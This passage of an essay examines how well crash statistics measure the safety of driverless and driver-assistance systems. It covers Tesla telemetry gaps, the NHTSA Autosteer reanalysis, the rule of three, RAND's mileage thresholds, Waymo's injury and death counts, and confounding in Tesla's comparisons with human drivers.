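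Even a company that owns the car doesn't necessarily know what happened to the people in a crash. In July 2025 one of Tesla's own robotaxis hit an SUV while turning right at 2 miles an hour. Tesla first reported only property damage and later changed the report to say that someone had gone to hospital, according to Fortune (2026). The crash also counts against using airbag deployment as a proxy for harm. A car moving at 2 miles an hour (about 3 km/h) can't lose 8 km/h by stopping, so unless the SUV struck it hard, the crash would not have met even Tesla's definition of a minor collision.

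Some dangerous events aren't crashes, so the federal crash data exclude them. The senators' letter mentions former Tesla workers who labelled video from customers' cars and described near misses with children and a car passing a school bus with its stop arm out. The letter also mentions robotaxis that freeze in the path of emergency vehicles. Tesla had video of the events the workers described, so its telemetry had worked and the events were missing only from the federal count.

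### When the miles are missing: Autosteer

Records can also lack exposure data, such as miles driven, which can make a system look much safer than it is. In January 2017 NHTSA announced that the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40% in Teslas after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. It calculated this from crash and mileage data that Tesla supplied for 43,781 cars. The agency did not publish the number of crashes or miles.

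Quality Control Systems Corp., a small statistics firm, sued for the data and received them 677 days after the announcement. Its reanalysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), traced the fall to missing mileage. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla apparently supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it. When the two matched, the mileage at installation was clear. For most cars, the readings differed or at least one was missing, and the agency counted the unknown miles as zero.

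| What the data contained | Cars | Airbag crashes before Autosteer | Miles before (millions) | Airbag crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Readings before and after, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| A reading after installation only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No reading on either side of installation | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
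| Other combinations | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |
| Total | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

The totals give 1.33 airbag crashes per million miles before Autosteer and 0.81 after, a fall of 39%. But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes come from cars to which NHTSA assigned no earlier miles. They raise the "before" rate and add nothing to its denominator. (The negative number in the table is real: for eleven cars without a final reading, the agency subtracted the mileage at installation from zero.)

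Without the roughly 29,000 cars that have no miles counted before Autosteer, the fall in the crash rate shrinks from 39% to about 11%. Even that figure is uncertain, because 8,881 of the remaining cars have a gap between their mileage readings. They drove some 58 million miles in that gap, more than twice as many as NHTSA counted for them before Autosteer. The data don't show how many of those miles came before installation. If all of them did, the crash rate for these cars rose by about 60%, but if none did, it fell by more than three-quarters.

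Only the 5,714 cars in the top row have complete mileage. Their rate of airbag crashes rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This doesn't show that Autosteer made Teslas more dangerous, because these cars are only 13% of the total and Quality Control Systems Corp. warned that it could not vouch for the data. In its statistical model, cars that had been driven further were less likely to have had an airbag crash, an odd result that suggests the records were wrong in some way.

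The sample also makes the period before Autosteer look safer than it was. A car written off before the software became available could never receive it, so the study left out both the car and its crash. Of the 86 cars with an airbag crash before Autosteer was installed, 83 went on to drive more miles after installation. The rates also cover all driving before and after installation, including miles driven with Autosteer switched off. The reanalysis shows that the 40% claim had no sound basis and leaves the effect of Autosteer unknown. By May 2018, NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory".

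### Why more miles don't bring back lost crashes

A fleet's recorded crash rate will be too low if a crash makes a trip's record more likely to be lost, as it does when the impact destroys the antenna. If the fleet lost one trip in ten at random, the rate would still be about right, because crashes and miles would be lost in about the same proportion.

Suppose a system has 0.2 serious crashes per million miles and the company's records capture 80% of them. After 100 million miles, the company has recorded 16 of 20 crashes. It estimates a rate of 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the number of events observed) of about 0.09 to 0.26. The estimate is too low, but the interval includes the true rate. After 10 billion miles, the company has recorded 1,600 of 2,000 crashes. The estimate is still 0.16, but the interval has narrowed to between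 0.152 and 0.168 and no longer includes the true rate.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out how this happens when a data set covers part of a population. The difference between the average in the data and the true average is exactly

*error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ*

Here ρ is the correlation between whether a case is in the data and its value. If cases with high values are more likely to be included, ρ is positive and the average comes out too high. In the same formula, f is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the values vary. The formula is algebraic and needs no assumptions about probability. It uses the share of the population rather than the number of cases, so whether a million records is a lot or very little depends on the size of the population.

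Random sampling keeps ρ extremely close to zero, but self-selection does not. Meng used a large survey from before the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a ρ of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, which means Trump's voters were very slightly less likely to respond and say so. If a survey with the same defect reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, the square root would be 9.95 and the standard deviation about 0.5, so the survey would understate Trump's support by 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a typical error of the same size. The usual formula for sampling error, which ignores ρ, would give the 2.3 million responses a margin of less than a tenth of a point.

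US health authorities counted covid vaccinations, so survey estimates of uptake could be checked against an official figure. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) did this for three surveys. One recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week. In April 2021 it was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people, and by May it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. A poll of about 1,000 people, from a panel recruited by random sampling of postal addresses, was off by about 4 points, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

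The Facebook survey had too few people without a college degree, who were also less likely to have had the vaccine. That explains some of the error, but the Census Bureau's estimate was still far too high after correcting for education. The errors also grew between January and May, so the surveys were wrong about the trend as well as the level. Bradley and colleagues point out that one might have hoped the bias would stay constant and cancel out. Tesla's comparison within its own fleet depends on the same assumption.

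A later study, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37% and one with 2,700 had an average error of 14%. Small surveys can be unreliable too. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with the official vaccination rate, and 29 differed from it by more than chance would explain.

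### How far the formula applies to a fleet

Unlike a pollster, a car company receives data on nearly all the miles its cars drive, so f is close to 1 and the square root in Meng's formula is close to zero. If the records are accurate, the error nearly disappears. Companies are right that this gives them an advantage over anyone working from a sample, and it would be wrong to infer from the election survey that Tesla's billions of miles are worth only a few hundred.

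But Meng's formula requires that the recorded values can be trusted, and a crash that destroys the car's antenna usually violates that condition. Tesla has the miles the car drove but no sign of the crash, so those miles go into the data as uneventful. The formula doesn't describe this error, because it is a wrong value rather than a missing case. Even if the company has every mile, the recorded crash rate is simply the true rate multiplied by the share of crashes it captures.

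The formula does apply if the last miles before a crash go missing along with the crash, and the error can then be larger than the high value of f suggests. For example, a fleet might drive a billion miles and have 200 serious crashes. If the company's records lack only 0.1% of the miles, but those miles include 20 of the crashes, the company will calculate a crash rate that is 10% too low. A correlation of only about −0.0014 is enough to produce this error. Because crashes are so rare, a company can have records of 99.9% of its miles and still be missing many of its crashes.

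Using only part of a fleet's data can bias a result. On the Article 39 page, Tesla reports that drivers using FSD on motorways showed a third as many signs of fatigue per mile as people who drove themselves. The FSD figure comes from 1.6 million miles, about 0.13% of the motorway miles in Tesla's collision data for FSD in 2025, and the manual figure comes from an even smaller share. The confidence interval is narrow, from 0.31 to 0.36 of the manual rate, but it accounts only for chance. The result may be quite accurate if Tesla picked those miles at random, but if it used whichever cars happened to have the right camera data, the size of the whole fleet would not correct any resulting bias.

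Changes in which crashes a company records can also look like changes in safety. In 2018 Tesla announced a "completely new telemetry stream" for crash statistics, according to Quality Control Systems Corp. If a new system captures crashes that the old one missed, the recorded crash rate rises even though the cars are no more dangerous, and the company looks worse because it improved its records.

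A researcher could measure what telemetry misses by taking a random sample of 500 police reports of serious Tesla crashes and asking the company to find them in its data. If it found 450, its coverage would be about 90%, give or take three points. Collecting more driving data could never provide this figure. The method would work best for deaths and serious injuries, which the police seldom fail to record. NHTSA had both telemetry and outside reports for the Autopilot crashes it reviewed, and it has since asked Tesla how the company learned of particular crashes, listing sources such as an internal data review and a privacy request. Its 2024 summary doesn't give the percentage of crashes that telemetry missed.

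## How many miles it takes to measure rare harms

A company with perfect records still needs enough harmful events to calculate a rate. On American roads, about one person dies per 100 million miles, and a single car driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 450 years to cover that distance. A fleet can cover it faster, but rarer harms take more miles to measure. Waymo has driven enough miles to measure serious injuries fairly well, but far too few to measure deaths.

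### The rule of three

Statisticians usually describe counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution. It applies if crashes happen at a constant average rate and one crash doesn't make another more or less likely. At a rate of λ crashes per mile, a fleet that drives n miles will have λn crashes on average, and the chance that it has exactly k is

*P(k) = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) / k!*

When k is zero, the formula shrinks to e^(−λn). At one crash per million miles, for example, a fleet has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a crash and a 5% chance of driving three million. So a company with three million crash-free miles can rule out a rate of one per million or worse with 95% confidence, because a fleet that bad would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time. In general, setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3:

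*miles needed without an event = 3 / target rate*

The rule also gives the highest incident rate consistent with a clean record. Tesla's clean record over 380,000 driverless miles rules out only rates above one incident per 127,000 miles, about five times the national crash rate, even if Tesla would have called every such crash notable.

### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, is the best-known use of this reasoning. It starts from the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million, the number of miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. The report also calculates the miles needed for two harder tasks and for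 less serious harms.

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than this, after no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it is about this high | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than this, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

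The margin of error on a count of x events is about 1.96 × √x, so a company must observe 96 deaths to measure its fatality rate to within 20%. At the fatality rate of human driving, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

Showing an improvement is harder because the company has to tell two similar rates apart. If human drivers have a rate of λ₀ and the automated fleet has a lower rate of λ₁, the miles needed are roughly

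*n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²*

The 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly declaring the fleet safer at 5%. The 0.842 gives a fleet that really is safer an 80% chance of passing the test. Without the 0.842, the requirement for a 20% improvement drops to 5 billion miles, but half of the fleets that really are safer would fail. The difference between the rates is squared, so small improvements take far more miles to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

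Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, called the 400 years that RAND's hundred cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles "just silly". A hundred thousand cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would take only 14 years. The arithmetic is right, and FSD has since passed 10 billion miles. At the national rate, that much driving would involve about 109 deaths, enough to measure a death rate to within 20%. FSD therefore has enough miles to measure its death rate, but the count of deaths is missing.

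But Kalra and Paddock chose a small fleet because they were asking whether a developer could prove its cars safe before selling them to the public. A company can collect billions of miles of data quickly only by releasing the system before proving it safe, so the public bears the risk while the company gathers the evidence.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) raises the better objection that *Driving to Safety* bases its larger figures on the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error hardly matters for a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, because it would have dozens of deaths over the required distance. For a fleet that is 80% safer, the formula above gives 177 million miles, which can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. Exact Poisson probabilities give about 580 million. Over that distance, human drivers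 would average 6.3 deaths, and a fleet with two or fewer would pass.

The billions of miles that people quote from RAND therefore apply to systems only slightly better than human drivers. A company whose system is far better can show this much sooner, but it would still take a long time.

### Waymo's serious-injury crashes

Waymo reports that over its 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. These figures imply three such crashes for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. The human figure is an estimate from local police records, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive.

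A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Relative to 58, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%. This interval treats the 58 as exact, but even if the correct figure were half as large, the reduction would still be between 70% and 98%.

Waymo argues that a few hundred million miles can be enough to compare with the trillions that Americans drive each year, which some people dispute. It cites an earlier result of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, which was 71% below the human rate. The confidence interval for that reduction is almost the same whether the human rate comes from 100 million miles or from trillions. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller dataset, and it depends on the number of crashes there and the size of the difference between the two rates.

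Waymo's results are much stronger evidence in some cities than in others. The counts below are calculated from its published miles, rates and percentages. The last column gives the chance that drivers with the human crash rate would have done as well by luck.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
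| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.08% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32.6 | 2 | under 0.01% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | under 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but ordinary drivers would have had about a one-in-seven chance of having none over the same distance. An earlier Waymo post called Atlanta "a clear illustration" of its safety after 5.4 million miles, partly because its cars had no serious crashes there, while human drivers would have had roughly 1.2. Human drivers would also have had none 30% of the time. The post had stronger evidence on airbag and injury crashes, which are common enough that the differences in Atlanta were statistically significant.

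With so few events, each decision about what to count matters. The total of one serious crash in Phoenix is hard to reconcile with the reports Waymo has filed. One report describes a fatal motorcycle crash in Tempe in September 2025. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces another, in which an SUV ran into a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale in June 2026 and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Both cities are part of greater Phoenix, so at least one of these crashes seems to be missing from the total. That may be because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report codes an injury as incapacitating or fatal, and marks the crash "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication.

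Adding one crash would change the interval to between 82% and 98% fewer, and doubling the count to six would change it to between 77% and 96% fewer. Waymo's advantage would remain in either case. The delay matters more for the trend. Waymo's figures to the end of 2025, 92% or 35 fewer, also imply three serious crashes, against 38 expected. In the next six months the expected number rose by 20 while Waymo's count stayed at three. That would be a remarkable half-year if the count doesn't change, but some police reports from those months may not have arrived yet.

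### Waymo's deaths

If nobody had died in a crash with a driverless Waymo by the end of June, the company would still have been just short of RAND's threshold. Driving 271.3 million miles without a death gives 94.8% confidence that the death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo was then driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it would have reached the threshold within days.

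But people have died in crashes involving Waymos. In a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, the Waymo was stationary, according to an NHTSA file. In the Tempe crash, the Waymo was moving at 8 miles an hour and slowing to turn into a parking lot, according to the report to NHTSA. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that the motorcyclist ran into the back of it, landed in the path of another car and died in hospital. Neither account suggests that the Waymo's driving was the main cause, but both deaths belong in the count because the human rate also includes deaths that the other driver caused.

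Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, about a third below the national rate. The confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 2.66, or from less than a tenth of the national rate to nearly two and a half times it. The comparison is also crude. The national rate covers all kinds of road, and it divides a death in a two-car crash by the miles of both cars, whereas the Waymo rate divides it by Waymo's miles alone.

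To show a death rate no higher than 1.09 after two deaths, Waymo would need 578 million miles in total, including another 307 million without a third death. At 4 million miles a week, those additional miles would take about a year and a half. Even if Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the national one, it would have only a 50% chance of driving them without another death. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a fatal crash in Dallas in August, after the data ended and outside the five areas that Waymo's statistics cover.

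Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately, and for now it counts them with serious injuries. It has published its fatal-crash benchmarks in advance and plans to make the comparison once its calculations indicate that it could detect a difference. This is good practice, because a company that recalculated every week and announced success the first time its results reached 95% confidence would run more than the intended 5% risk of a false success.

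### What evidence from before the road is worth

The rule of three uses no information about a car except its mileage. Developers always have other evidence about a car, and safety engineers have long argued about how much that evidence is worth.

The argument began with aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not establish the reliability such systems need. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Their example was a claim of no more than one accident per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would require one aircraft to fly for over 340,000 years without an accident. In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini recalls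 arguing that flying before certification added almost nothing to the engineers' existing confidence, and that the other evidence wasn't strong enough to justify the claim either.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applies this reasoning to RAND's question. Its method, conservative Bayesian inference, combines road miles with any confidence the assessor had beforehand. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to assign a probability to every possible crash rate, which usually means inventing most of the probabilities. With the conservative method, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with that statement.

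In their main example the developer aims for a car a hundred times safer than human drivers. From simulations and checks on the car's backup safety systems, an assessor is 90% confident that it has succeeded. These are odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the road miles have to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1. In the least favourable case, a car that missed its goal is only just worse than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to tell from a good one. The calculation is then

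*n = ln(19 / prior odds) / (p − ε)*

where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the developer's goal, a hundredth of it. The answer is 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the odds have to improve by a factor of 171, and the answer is 476 million.

Good engineering evidence can therefore replace about 400 million miles of driving. So two careful people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same 100 million miles if only one of them has seen the company's safety tests. The company's advantage here comes from knowing how it built and tested the car, not from the size of its fleet. With these starting beliefs, though, no number of miles would justify saying that the car is better than the developer's original goal.

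A death changes the calculation drastically. Applying the same theorem to RAND's threshold gives these totals, beside those from the plain Poisson method:

| Deaths so far | Poisson method | Assessor 90% confident beforehand | Assessor 10% confident beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 69 million | 476 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 1.6 billion | 2.0 billion |
| 2 | 578 million | 3.0 billion | 3.4 billion |
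| 3 | 711 million | 4.5 billion | 4.9 billion |

The least favourable assumption is now that a car which met its goal is nearly perfect, with one death per million billion miles, the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues allow. A car just worse than a human driver is about 11 million times more likely to cause a death than this one, so it takes roughly 1.5 billion further miles to outweigh the evidence of a death. Prior confidence in the car still saves 400 million miles, but this is now a small part of the total.

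The penalty looks too harsh for crashes like Waymo's. Zhao and colleagues base the lowest possible rate on breakdowns such as a burst tyre, which could happen to a car with flawless software. But the deaths in San Francisco and Tempe involved other people's vehicles hitting a stationary or slow-moving Waymo, and no software could reduce such crashes to one per million billion miles. If the lowest possible rate were one death per 100 billion miles, the requirement after two deaths would fall from 3 billion miles to about 1.35 billion, still five times what Waymo had driven.

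### Lesser crashes, near misses and simulation

Because deaths are too rare to count, companies and researchers measure something more common and infer the risk of death from it. Each substitute requires an assumption about how it relates to deaths.

Less severe crashes are the obvious alternative to fatal ones for measuring safety. By RAND's figures, American drivers cause about 71 reported injuries for every death, so injury rates become reliable after far fewer miles. If the ratio were the same for automated cars, a fall in injuries would mean an equal percentage fall in deaths. Waymo's results give reason to doubt that the ratio is the same. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a 68% reduction in crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million miles. Waymo's own figures are 82% for injury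 crashes and 95% for serious ones. Projecting the reduction in serious crashes from the reduction in minor ones would have greatly underestimated the benefit.

The ratio changes because Waymo's cars have different crashes from human drivers. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15, or 96% fewer. Waymo had only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, 88 instead of 169, and these make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. The evidence is weaker for head-on crashes than for crashes overall. Human drivers would have had 13 in which an airbag went off and Waymo had nine, a difference that could easily be chance.

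None of this shows whether deaths have fallen more or less than injuries. If the death rate had fallen by the same 82% from the national rate, there would still be about a one in ten chance of two or more deaths.

Near misses are even more common, and a company can collect huge numbers of them from its telemetry. To use them to measure safety, it has to assume that near misses turn into crashes about as often for the software as for a person, and that the car detects them. A car that never detects a pedestrian and happens to pass a foot away records an ordinary trip, even though this is more dangerous than braking hard for the pedestrian, which it would record as a near miss.

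During testing, the usual proxy for harm was the disengagement, in which a safety driver takes over from the software. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues analysed 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's tests and estimated that the median distance to the next one had reached 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They considered such forecasts useful for planning tests but dangerous as evidence of safety. As the software improves, safety drivers may come to trust it and take over less often, even when they should. A company that wants better figures also has an incentive to reduce takeovers instead of danger. If the latest software change has made the car worse, the forecast won't reflect it until something goes wrong.

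A company can use simulation to test its software in crashes that would take decades to encounter on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is good evidence that the software wouldn't repeat those drivers' mistakes. But reconstructions of crashes that people caused don't test for crashes that only a computer would cause, such as one that happens because the car reached the edge of its permitted area and stopped in a motorway lane.

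The simulated traffic also has to behave like real traffic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared reconstructed real crashes with crashes from two existing simulation methods. Real drivers mostly braked in the last seconds, while simulated drivers mostly kept accelerating towards the car under test. The mix of crash types also differed from that in the real crashes. Software that copes well with drivers who accelerate towards it might do worse with ordinary drivers who react late, and we can't convert a score from such a test into deaths per mile. Peng and colleagues built a simulator that matches real crashes more closely, but they guided it with records of crashes between human drivers, so it shares the limits of the Chandler study.

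### When failures arrive together

All the mileage figures so far depend on the Poisson model, which assumes that crashes are independent and happen at a constant rate. Koopman (2025), in the same mailing-list thread as Jones, listed several reasons why the rate may not be constant, including frequent software updates and changing surroundings. Crashes may also not be independent. One human driver falling asleep doesn't cause others to do the same, but cars in an automated fleet run the same software and often rely on the same servers, maps and mobile networks, so one fault can affect hundreds of them in the same minute.

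In February 2026, Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, announced that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. At the beginning of April, the service appeared to shut down suddenly in Wuhan. Its cars stopped all over the city, some on motorways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have resulted.

Engineers usually want an automated car to stop when its software can't handle a situation, and on a quiet street that is often the right choice. But stopping can also go wrong, as it did in October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't cleared to use. The car stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it. The fifth, an SUV, collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained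 of back pain. Nothing hit the Waymo, so the company's rules exclude the crash from its comparison with human drivers. If a hundred cars made the same mistake in the same hour, emergency services would have to deal with all of them at once, unlike a hundred separate mistakes spread over a year.

A good record is also less informative when crashes can happen in clusters. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that Waymo's software had a hidden fault that occurred once per 500 million miles and caused 40 serious crashes at once. On average, it would add 0.08 serious crashes per million miles to the 0.01 that Waymo has measured. The true reduction compared with human drivers would then be 57%, far below the interval of 85% to 99%. Yet there would be a 58% chance that the fault had not appeared in the first 271 million miles. If the fault occurred once per 200 million miles, Waymo's cars would be about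 as dangerous as human drivers, and there would still be a one-in-four chance that it had not yet appeared.

Nothing suggests that Waymo's software has such a fault, and human crashes cluster too, for instance when a road freezes. But the Poisson interval does not account for this possibility, and ordinary miles do little to exclude it. For a fault that a power cut would trigger, the relevant exposure is the number of power cuts. If a fleet has been through ten power cuts without a serious crash, we can rule out only a risk above 26% that the next power cut will cause one, however many miles the fleet drove in between.

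## Comparing the system with human drivers

To show that its system is safer than human drivers, a company has to compare their crash rates for similar driving. If the automated miles come from easier roads or newer cars, the system will look safer than it is. Statisticians call it confounding when a difference between the compared groups produces a difference in results by itself.

### A system that does nothing

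Suppose a car maker sells a driver-assistance system that has no effect on safety at all. Its cars crash 0.1 times per million miles on motorways and 0.5 times in cities, whether the system is on or off. Drivers prefer to use it on motorways, which account for 90% of the miles with the system on and 40% of the miles with it off. The overall crash rates are then

*on: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 per million miles*

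*off: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34 per million miles*

The maker can truthfully announce that its cars crash 2.4 times as often with the system off, however many miles it collects.

The illusion disappears if the maker compares motorways with motorways and cities with cities, because each of those ratios is 1. The maker can also calculate how many crashes hand-driven cars would have had on the mix of roads where people used the system, and compare that with the number that happened with the system on. But both methods correct only for differences that the maker has recorded. If drivers also switch the system off in the rain, and the maker hasn't sorted the miles by weather, the comparison will still favour the system because a larger share of its miles were on dry roads.

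Confounding can also make a system look worse. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), the share of FSD miles driven off motorways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At FSD's 2025 crash rates for each kind of road, that shift alone would raise its overall crash rate by about 7%, so part of any rise in the overall rate may come from where people use FSD.

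### Where Tesla's multiple comes from

By November 2026, Tesla was advertising that FSD had nine times fewer major collisions (those that fire an airbag or similar device) than human drivers, Motorhead writes. The figures Tesla released that February were based on 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion FSD miles in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Internet Info Agency (2026) gave the distances for the other groups.

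| Group | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles | Rate relative to FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla on FSD | 5.3 million | 0.19 | 1 |
| Hand-driven Tesla with active safety features | 2.18 million | 0.46 | 2.4 |
| Hand-driven Tesla without them | 860,000 | 1.16 | 6.2 |
| US average | 660,000 | 1.52 | 8.0 |

The eightfold gap between the top and bottom rows is the product of three smaller ones. The average American vehicle has 1.3 times the crash rate of an old Tesla without active safety features. The old Tesla has 2.5 times the rate of a newer one that has them, and the newer one has 2.4 times the rate of a Tesla on FSD. Only the last factor has anything to do with FSD. Someone who drives a newer Tesla by hand already has less than a third of the national rate, if the table is right. (That the last factor matches the useless system in the example is a coincidence,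 but a good reason to look at it closely.)

Koopman made this point about the figures Tesla published in November 2025. On motorways, Teslas using FSD covered 8.9 million miles per major collision, 5.9 times as many as the average American vehicle's 1.5 million. But Teslas with active safety features covered 5 million miles per major collision without FSD. An owner deciding whether to switch FSD on should compare the same car with the system on and off, which gives a ratio of 1.8.

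### What the US average measures

The bottom row of the table is also flawed, because Tesla used different criteria for its own crashes and the country's. Reuters examined Tesla's method in a May 2026 investigation, which the trade magazine Carrier Management carried in full. Tesla counted its own crashes by whether an airbag or similar device fired. For the national figure, it used a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Cars often need a tow after crashes too mild to set off an airbag, so the national figure includes many crashes that Tesla would not have counted as major.

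Tesla judged the tow-away sample to be the closest match because, of the two other federal sources it considered, one consists mostly of crashes with only property damage and the other covers only deaths. But the tow-away data also record whether airbags deployed, so Tesla could have selected only those crashes.

Tesla also counted every vehicle involved in a tow-away crash, including those that drove away. Waymo's published human benchmarks for the cities where it operates suggest how much this can matter. Human-driven vehicles there are in crashes where an airbag deploys in any vehicle 1.61 times per million miles, but their own airbags deploy only 1.06 times per million miles.

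Tesla was then claiming that cars using FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters, counting only airbag-deployment crashes for both groups, and got about three times as far. Two other traffic-safety researchers checked his calculation and agreed with it. The comparison had other flaws, so Benedetti did not conclude that FSD was three times as safe as a human driver.

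Some of the mismatches make Tesla look less safe by comparison. It counts a collision as major even if only a seat-belt pre-tensioner fires, and the police don't hear about every crash in the country. But if the same correction applied to the February figures, the eightfold gap would shrink to about 2.4, and hand-driven Teslas with active safety features would be roughly level with the average American vehicle. This estimate is rough because the ten and the three are both rounded.

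Matching human drivers would not be much of an achievement for Tesla's system, because Teslas are newer than most cars on the road. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility figures cited by Reuters. Between those model years, almost all manufacturers added automatic braking and blind-spot monitoring. Ten of the 11 safety researchers Reuters interviewed said the age gap skewed the results, and ten said the statistics amounted to misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

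Tesla also publishes separate US averages for motorways and other roads, but these are estimates. Tesla explains that the federal sources have no comparable breakdown, so it split the national rate in the same proportions as the crash rates of its own hand-driven cars. It estimated the national rate of minor collisions the same way, from the ratio of minor to major collisions in its fleet. Any error in the overall US average therefore carries over into these figures. When Tesla advertised seven times fewer major collisions and seven times fewer minor ones, the second claim was much less independent of the first than it looked.

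Tesla fixed one fault in November 2025, when it stopped pooling FSD with Autopilot, which is meant for motorways, where cars cover long distances with few crashes. Its claimed safety advantage then fell from ten times to seven, but it kept the tow-away benchmark. Two senators suggested in a letter from the Office of Senator Markey that Tesla may have chosen this benchmark intentionally. The evidence for that is thin, since Tesla describes the choice openly in its notes, but few people who see the headline will read them.

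Tesla also uses the multiple to claim that FSD could save more than 32,000 American lives a year. Researchers told Reuters that this estimate was meaningless, because it is based on a Tesla on FSD replacing every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, and being at least seven times safer than each one. Tesla also gave its figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, according to *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026).

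### Tesla's own fleet as the benchmark

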